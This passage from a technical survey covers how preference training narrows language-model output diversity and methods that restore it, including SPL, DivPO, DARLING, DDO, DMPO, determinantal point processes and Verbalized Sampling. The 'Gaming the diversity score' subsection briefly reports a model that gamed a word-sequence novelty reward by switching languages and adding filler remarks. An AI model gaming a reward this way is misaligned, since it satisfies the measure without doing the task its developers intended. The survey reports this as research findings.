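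$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the raters' odds enter unchanged. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the answer that 70% of raters prefer.

| α | β | Equal reference probabilities | Reference favours the majority's answer 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
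| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 84% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 70% | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

The last column shows why separate weights help. Ordinary training with $\beta = 1$ fully preserves the reference model's bias toward any option, while SPL can reduce the reference model's influence without exaggerating the majority preference.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on chat comparisons, holding $\beta$ at 0.1 and varying $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared the results with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature scaling in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, and beat every sampling method they tried in six. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses instead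 of single tokens, so the best response remains the most likely one.

Variety also helped on difficult math problems. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest grade-school problems, SPL beat ordinary DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since concentrating on the most likely solution works well when that solution is usually right.

SPL worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, and quality fell as SPL approached full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the raters' choices is one reason. Another possible reason is that with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the reference probability enters the formula only as its tenth root. A garbled response that the reference model considers $10^{50}$ times less likely than a fluent one would then start out only 100,000 times less likely, and there are vastly more garbled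 responses than fluent ones.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues reach a similar objective by asking which penalty would make a model's probabilities match its rewards exactly, so that $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Let $R(\pi)$ be an unknown term added to the reward of a response with probability $\pi$. At the optimum, shifting probability between responses gains nothing, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ is the same for all of them. Matching requires $r = \log \pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

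$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big(\pi R(\pi)\big) = -\log \pi + \text{constant},$$

and integrating gives $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy, so exact matching requires an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no pull towards the reference model. This is the last row of the table above.

Without that pull, the models wrote unnatural text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. The perplexity for OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, was about 2,344 with preference matching and 7 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the entropy bonus to responses with high enough probability under the reference model, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

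With this conditional version, the models wrote readable text, and the divergence between their preferences and the reward model's fell by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2's average divergence was still 1.57, the same as if a model always chose an answer that the reward model favours only 21% of the time. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, its responses more than doubled in length, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The method therefore brought the models closer to the target but did not make their output more varied by this measure.

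### Training on samples from the target

A developer who has examples from the target population can train on them directly instead of using rewards. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question with fixed options.

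Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they offered about one third to two thirds as many effective choices as people did. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on small samples could make the ratio worse, as on one survey where Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 early in training before recovering.

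The models' answers also became more accurate overall, which a collision ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee. Before training, matching the human answers would typically have required moving 32% to 76% of the total probability to other options. After training on all the data, it would have required moving only 6% to 11%.

The same method also reduced variety in models that had too much. For programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured similarity by the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program into that of another. The Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people and the Qwen models wrote more varied ones, with the ratio of model to human variety ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models. Training on accepted human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

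They also prove that a model close enough to its target must have about the right diversity:

$$|C(\text{model}) - C(\text{target})| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})}.$$

A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. The guarantee soon becomes useless for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token program has a total divergence of 2, and the formula allows any gap.

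More preference data would not have the same effect as more survey answers, because extra comparisons only bring the model closer to the usual optimum, which has a collision ratio of 1.7 in the example with 70/30 raters. Training on samples works because the target is the distribution of people's answers. It can still go wrong if the samples are narrow, as in Springer and colleagues' experiments, where models lost variety as SFT data increased.

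Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to many targets at once in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks with varied answers, such as individuals' survey responses, poems in a given form and random numbers. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists example outputs in random order. To predict the first example well, the model must spread its probability over everything that fits the description. It learns from the later examples to adjust to the particular person or source.

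Standard instruction tuning seems to damage this ability to adjust. Across 76 comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, accuracy on such tasks fell significantly in 35 and rose in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. Spectrum Tuning, which starts from the base model, predicted multiple-choice answers on new tasks better than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, on a measure that accounts for the model's probabilities. Its most likely answer was right about as often as the base model's, and on free text the two mostly tied. Because the method trains models to fit distributions rather than hold conversations, a developer would still have to combine it with ordinary chatbot training.

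Other recent methods change the SFT loss. Skobelev and colleagues cite GEM and SED-SFT, which use entropy to preserve variety, and TOFU, which emphasizes rare patterns. These methods could help when data are scarce, but the researchers found plain SFT was enough in their experiments once the models had plenty of examples from the target distribution.

### Whose distribution to match

A film recommender can use each viewer's history as the target. A language model that gives everyone the same distribution needs a single target, and its developers have to decide whether to base it on the opinions of the raters, the users or the public. If opinion splits 90/10 in one country and 30/70 in another of the same size, a shared target of 60/40 is wrong for both.

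Matching a population's preferences also serves individuals less well than matching one person's history. The romance fan sees the whole list and can pick an action film from it, but a chatbot's user usually sees one answer. If 70% of users want one answer and 30% want another, a model that answers in those proportions gives people the answer they want 58% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer raises that to 70% but never satisfies the minority. Proportional answers therefore lower average satisfaction, and the case for them rests on fairness to minorities and variety across society.

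A personal target would avoid this trade-off, but it is hard to infer from a few answers. Sorensen and colleagues gave models up to 21 of a person's earlier answers to the World Values Survey and asked them to predict the next one. Their tuned models were right 42% to 44% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% for the base models.

Rewards fitted to pooled comparisons may not describe the population correctly. In the earlier example of wedding poems, 60% of raters like the funny poem best, 40% like the tender one best, and none like the solemn one best. A model trained with exact preference matching would write the tender poem 51% of the time, the funny one 38% and the solemn one 11%. The method matches the Bradley-Terry model's summary of the comparisons, which can differ from the shares of people who want each answer. Survey answers avoid this problem because they record people's choices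 directly.

### Facts, tastes and mistakes

Proportional answers make sense for contested values and matters of taste, but on a factual question, if 30% of people believe a misconception, a model that matches public opinion will repeat it 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Someone has to decide which prompts those are, and many involve both values and facts. For example, the best way to reduce inequality depends partly on values and partly on what each policy does.

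Matching also preserves raters' biases, although it stops training from magnifying them. If raters choose the more typical of two equally good responses 59% of the time, a proportional model will do the same, whereas the usual optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would choose it about 97% of the time.

Mistakes are harder to handle. If every rater prefers the same answer but marks the wrong one 20% of the time, the comparisons look exactly as if a fifth of the raters had different tastes, and a proportional model would give the worse answer 20% of the time. Developers could distinguish the two cases by showing raters the same pair again some weeks later, since raters with different tastes will mostly repeat their choice, while those who made a mistake will mostly change it.

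## Diversity terms in training and varied lists of answers

Calibration needs a target mix, and for most requests nobody has measured one. A recommender without a target can still avoid filling a list with near-copies. Several recent training methods similarly discourage repetition in language models by building a measure of variety into the data, the reward or the penalty.

### Removing near-copies from a list

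Maximal marginal relevance, a rule that search researchers introduced in the late 1990s, builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, s(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in I}\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j).$$

Here $s(i)$ is the item's relevance score, $I$ is the list so far, and $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two items on a scale of 0 to 1. A higher $\lambda$ gives relevance more weight.

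Suppose a page has room for two films and there are three candidates: a space adventure with a score of 0.90, its sequel with 0.85 and a cookery documentary with 0.60. The adventure and its sequel have a similarity of 0.9, and the documentary has a similarity of 0.1 to both. The adventure takes first place. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the sequel's value is $0.7 \times 0.85 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.325$ and the documentary's is 0.39, so the documentary takes second place. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.76, the sequel takes second place instead.

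This rule considers only the most similar item already on the list, so it can miss an item that overlaps with several others. A determinantal point process scores the whole set at once. It treats each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction represents its content, and it favours sets of arrows that span a large volume. For two items, the squared volume is

$$s(i)^2\, s(j)^2 \left(1 - \mathrm{sim}(i,j)^2\right),$$

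which comes to 0.11 for the adventure and its sequel and 0.29 for the adventure and the documentary. For larger sets, it is the determinant of a matrix of relevance and similarity. A romantic comedy exactly halfway between a pure romance and a pure comedy has a similarity of 0.71 to each, but a list of all three has a volume of zero, because the third film adds no new direction. Finding the best list directly is expensive, as *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) notes, so large services need approximations.

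Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, used a determinantal point process to rerank YouTube's recommendations and reported substantial short- and long-term increases in engagement. At Pinterest, Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, used the same method as part of a system to diversify results, for example by skin tone. Diversity improved significantly, and measures of usefulness stayed level or rose. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, adapted the method for the French service pass Culture by giving each user's preferences more weight.

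Higher engagement suggests that people like varied lists, but it doesn't show that they collectively watch a wider range of videos. If 100 equal groups of viewers each get ten films from their own favourite genre, every list covers one genre, and the effective number of films across all viewers is 1,000. A diversity rule could instead give everyone the same ten hits, each from a different genre. Each list would then cover ten genres, but the effective number of films across all viewers would fall to 10. Neither formula above prevents this, because both compare items only within one user's list.

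Diversity terms used in training an unpersonalized language model don't have this weakness, because training that varies the answers across 16 samples also varies the answers 16 users receive.

### Rare winners and common losers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes which responses it compares. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then picks the rarest response among those near the top of the reward range as the winner, and the most common response among those near the bottom as the loser. In effect, the training pairs favor less typical responses, which is the opposite of typicality bias.

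In DivPO, a setting called $\rho$ determines the size of the groups of best and worst responses. At 0%, DivPO compares the single best response with the single worst, as standard DPO would. At 50%, every response belongs to one of the two groups. A response can count as rare if it has a low probability under the model, uses uncommon words or is judged rare by another language model.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, 10,000 times each. The original chat model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. Diversity was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods drew new samples throughout training. The paper's headline gain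 of 45.6% is the difference between DPO and DivPO in percentage points, and DivPO's diversity was more than six times as high. A separate reward model rated the two trained models' outputs about equally. But every valid output had earned the same reward in training, so DivPO didn't have to give up quality for rarity.

DivPO did lose some quality on a second task, which asked for five words to use in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, its answers were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower for quality. The original Llama model then expanded the words into one-paragraph stories. The stories from DivPO's words contained only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's and scored about 2% lower for quality. The number of distinct words is also a weak measure of how much plots differ, as Olmo 3's stories showed.

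### Rewards for quality and difference

DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, puts the diversity measure into the reward. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it, and training uses

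$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} \times \text{diversity}.$$

In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the two remaining jokes score 1. If the bug jokes had a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7, the rewards would be 0.6 and 0.7, so the less common jokes would receive a higher reward despite being worse.

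The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compares responses, and its average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many possible answers. GRPO rewards only quality.

| Version | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
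| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING preserved the original model's variety and had the highest win rate. Besides adding a diversity reward, it omits GRPO's step of dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. Removing the division from GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6%, which accounts for more than half of DARLING's advantage in quality. The removal explains little of the gain in variety, since GRPO still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. Adding the diversity reward but keeping the division gave only 3.35, so the reward worked well only when the division was also removed.

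On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored slightly lower than GRPO, winning 31.1% of comparisons while GRPO won 33.9%, but the difference was within the margin of error. On competition mathematics, DARLING improved accuracy both on the first attempt and over many attempts.

### Gaming the diversity score

An automatic measure of variety can reward differences that readers don't care about. A shop that compared only product codes would count one kettle in six colours as a diverse list. When Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in only one response, their mathematics model learned to raise the count by switching to another language or adding remarks about how difficult the problem was. With this count, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% under ordinary GRPO and 26.9% with the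 classifier.

A classifier that compares meaning is harder to game, but people can disagree with it about which answers count as different. Asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, Llama 3.3 70B recommended Amazon four times out of four. After DARLING training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. The researchers regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but a shopper might count them as the same answer. DARLING's classifier was also trained on the same human judgments as NoveltyBench's, so an error in those judgments could raise both the training reward and the test score.

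### Penalties and targets for several solutions

The next two methods use rewards from checkable answers, so they are only indirect evidence about training on raters' preferences. *The Choice of Divergence* changes both the type of penalty and the prompts it applies to. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. On problems it nearly always solves, a forward KL or JS penalty keeps the model close to its earlier correct answers during training. The harder problems have no penalty, so the model can change freely on them.

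The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Bird, a test of writing database queries. The last column is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 16 attempts. That share depends on the variety of its attempts as well as its skill.

| Training | Most likely answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% |
| No penalty (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% |
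| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% |
| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| JS, with the penalty on all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% |

On this test, forward KL was no better than the usual reverse KL at preserving success over 16 attempts. It did clearly better on Spider, a set of queries unlike those in training, scoring 85.7% compared with 80.6% for reverse KL. Applying the JS penalty to every problem gave the best result over 16 attempts, but made the most likely answer correct less often than with no penalty.

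*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a target distribution instead. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of solutions and gives each a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the solution's reward and $\alpha$ sets how even the shares are. It then compares these targets with shares computed from the model's own probabilities and adds the average squared difference to GRPO's loss.

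DMPO was tested on problems that have many valid solutions of varying quality, such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio, which measures how close a solution comes to a good reference solution and is zero for invalid ones, was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. DMPO did not reduce quality on average, although it did worse than GRPO on some individual tests of visual reasoning.

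These figures measure how good the solutions were, and it is less clear that DMPO made them more varied. The model's output had lower entropy than with GRPO, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident reasoning combined with "structured diversity". The lower entropy may instead come from how DMPO computes the model's shares. It uses the average log-probability per token, to avoid penalizing long solutions. Take two 400-token solutions with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and let $\alpha$ be 1. The target shares are about 52% and 48%, and the model matches them exactly when the averages differ by 0.1. Over 400 tokens, that difference makes the first solution $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, times as likely as the second, so a model can match the target shares and still almost never write the second solution.

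### Several routes to the same goal

Variety also matters for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent with only one way to buy a laptop charger fails if a page it needs is down. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DDO, that starts with a successful attempt and returns to a decision partway through it. A larger expert model suggests other actions at that point and continues the task from each one to the end, to find out which also succeed.

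Standard DPO would train the agent to prefer successes to failures, with no target for how to divide probability among the successes. DDO gives each successful action a target probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$, normally with $\alpha = 0.5$. If one successful action is nine times as likely as another under the reference model, the target makes it three times as likely. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would keep the original ratio, and setting it to 0 would make the actions equally likely, as MARA does for acceptable answers. In a navigation game, $\alpha = 0.5$ gave both the highest success rate and the most varied successes.

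The table gives averages over two games and a simulated online shop. Coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Version | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, adapted to agents | 0.67–0.69 | 0.32–0.33 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DDO improved both measures, but coverage rises automatically when more attempts succeed. Dividing the average coverage by the average success rate gives about 0.55 strategies per success before preference training, 0.46 after DPO and 0.53 after DDO. By this rough calculation, DDO mostly preserved the variety that DPO removed. That variety was useful. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful attempt with a different one, the DDO agent still reached the goal 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO agent.

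The method didn't lower the success rate, but it requires extra computation and restricts where developers can use it. Its expert model had 122 billion parameters, while the agent had only 1.7 billion. The environment must also allow a return to an earlier state, which is easy in a game but impossible after a real purchase.

### Asking for a list with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. Instead of requesting one joke about coffee, the user asks the model for, say, five, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues argue that training narrows the answers to different kinds of request in different ways. In their account, the most likely answer to a request for one joke is a stereotypical joke, while the most likely answer to a request for a distribution is a set of jokes with probabilities, which can resemble what the base model learned. When they asked Claude 4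 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the averaged probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text, whereas direct requests mostly produced California and Texas.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, embedding diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with this prompt as with direct requests. Human raters also found its outputs more varied when they scored pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

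| | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in diversity. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. The diversity gain was 1.5 to 2 times as large in larger models. The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, where versions that asked the model to reason first or to continue over several turns avoided the loss.

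A list of answers has the same weakness as varied recommendations, because everyone may get the same list. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses per prompt in batches of five. If all six batches had contained the same five jokes, 83% of the possible pairs of responses would still have been different jokes. A high diversity score therefore doesn't guarantee that different users see different lists. A choice of five doesn't guarantee varied results either. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request five plots still wrote more similar stories than writers without help.

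### Whether a prompt can repair the loss

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model's training. They tested this by switching off the Think models' written reasoning, which barely changed the variety of the answers. They didn't try asking the models for several answers with probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues compared direct requests with Verbalized Sampling at successive training stages, using poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30%. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests, so it recovered a little over half of the diversity that direct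 requests lost.

This result contradicts the claim that nothing can be done after training, but it supports a weaker version, since a third of the base model's diversity was still missing. The two results also come from very different models. Karouzos and colleagues tested models with 7 billion parameters, and smaller models gained less from the prompt in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Running Verbalized Sampling on each version of Olmo 3 would settle more of the disagreement.

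Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, offer a reason the prompt helps. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Across five tasks, the average error was at least 0.43 for each of the eight prompts that asked for one answer per call, including those with step-by-step reasoning. It was 0.03 when they asked the model to describe the distribution instead, but the prompts had already stated the target, so the model needed to do little more than repeat it.

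A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, because the model didn't have the results in its prompt. Asking the model once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22. Combining answers from 100 simulated respondents gave an error of 0.46, and changing the order of the options and the wording of the questions between calls reduced that error by 21%. On these questions, asking for the distribution worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling.

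Post-training seems to widen the gap between describing the range of possible answers and sampling from it. In OLMo 2, the average sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Base models also sampled unreliably, but some of what they learned about the range of possible answers evidently survives post-training.

Jang and colleagues' results also suggest leaving the random choice to ordinary software. An application could ask the model for five answers with probabilities, then use a random number generator to pick the one each user sees. Users would get different answers even if the model wrote the same list every time, but in that case the effective number of answers could not exceed five.
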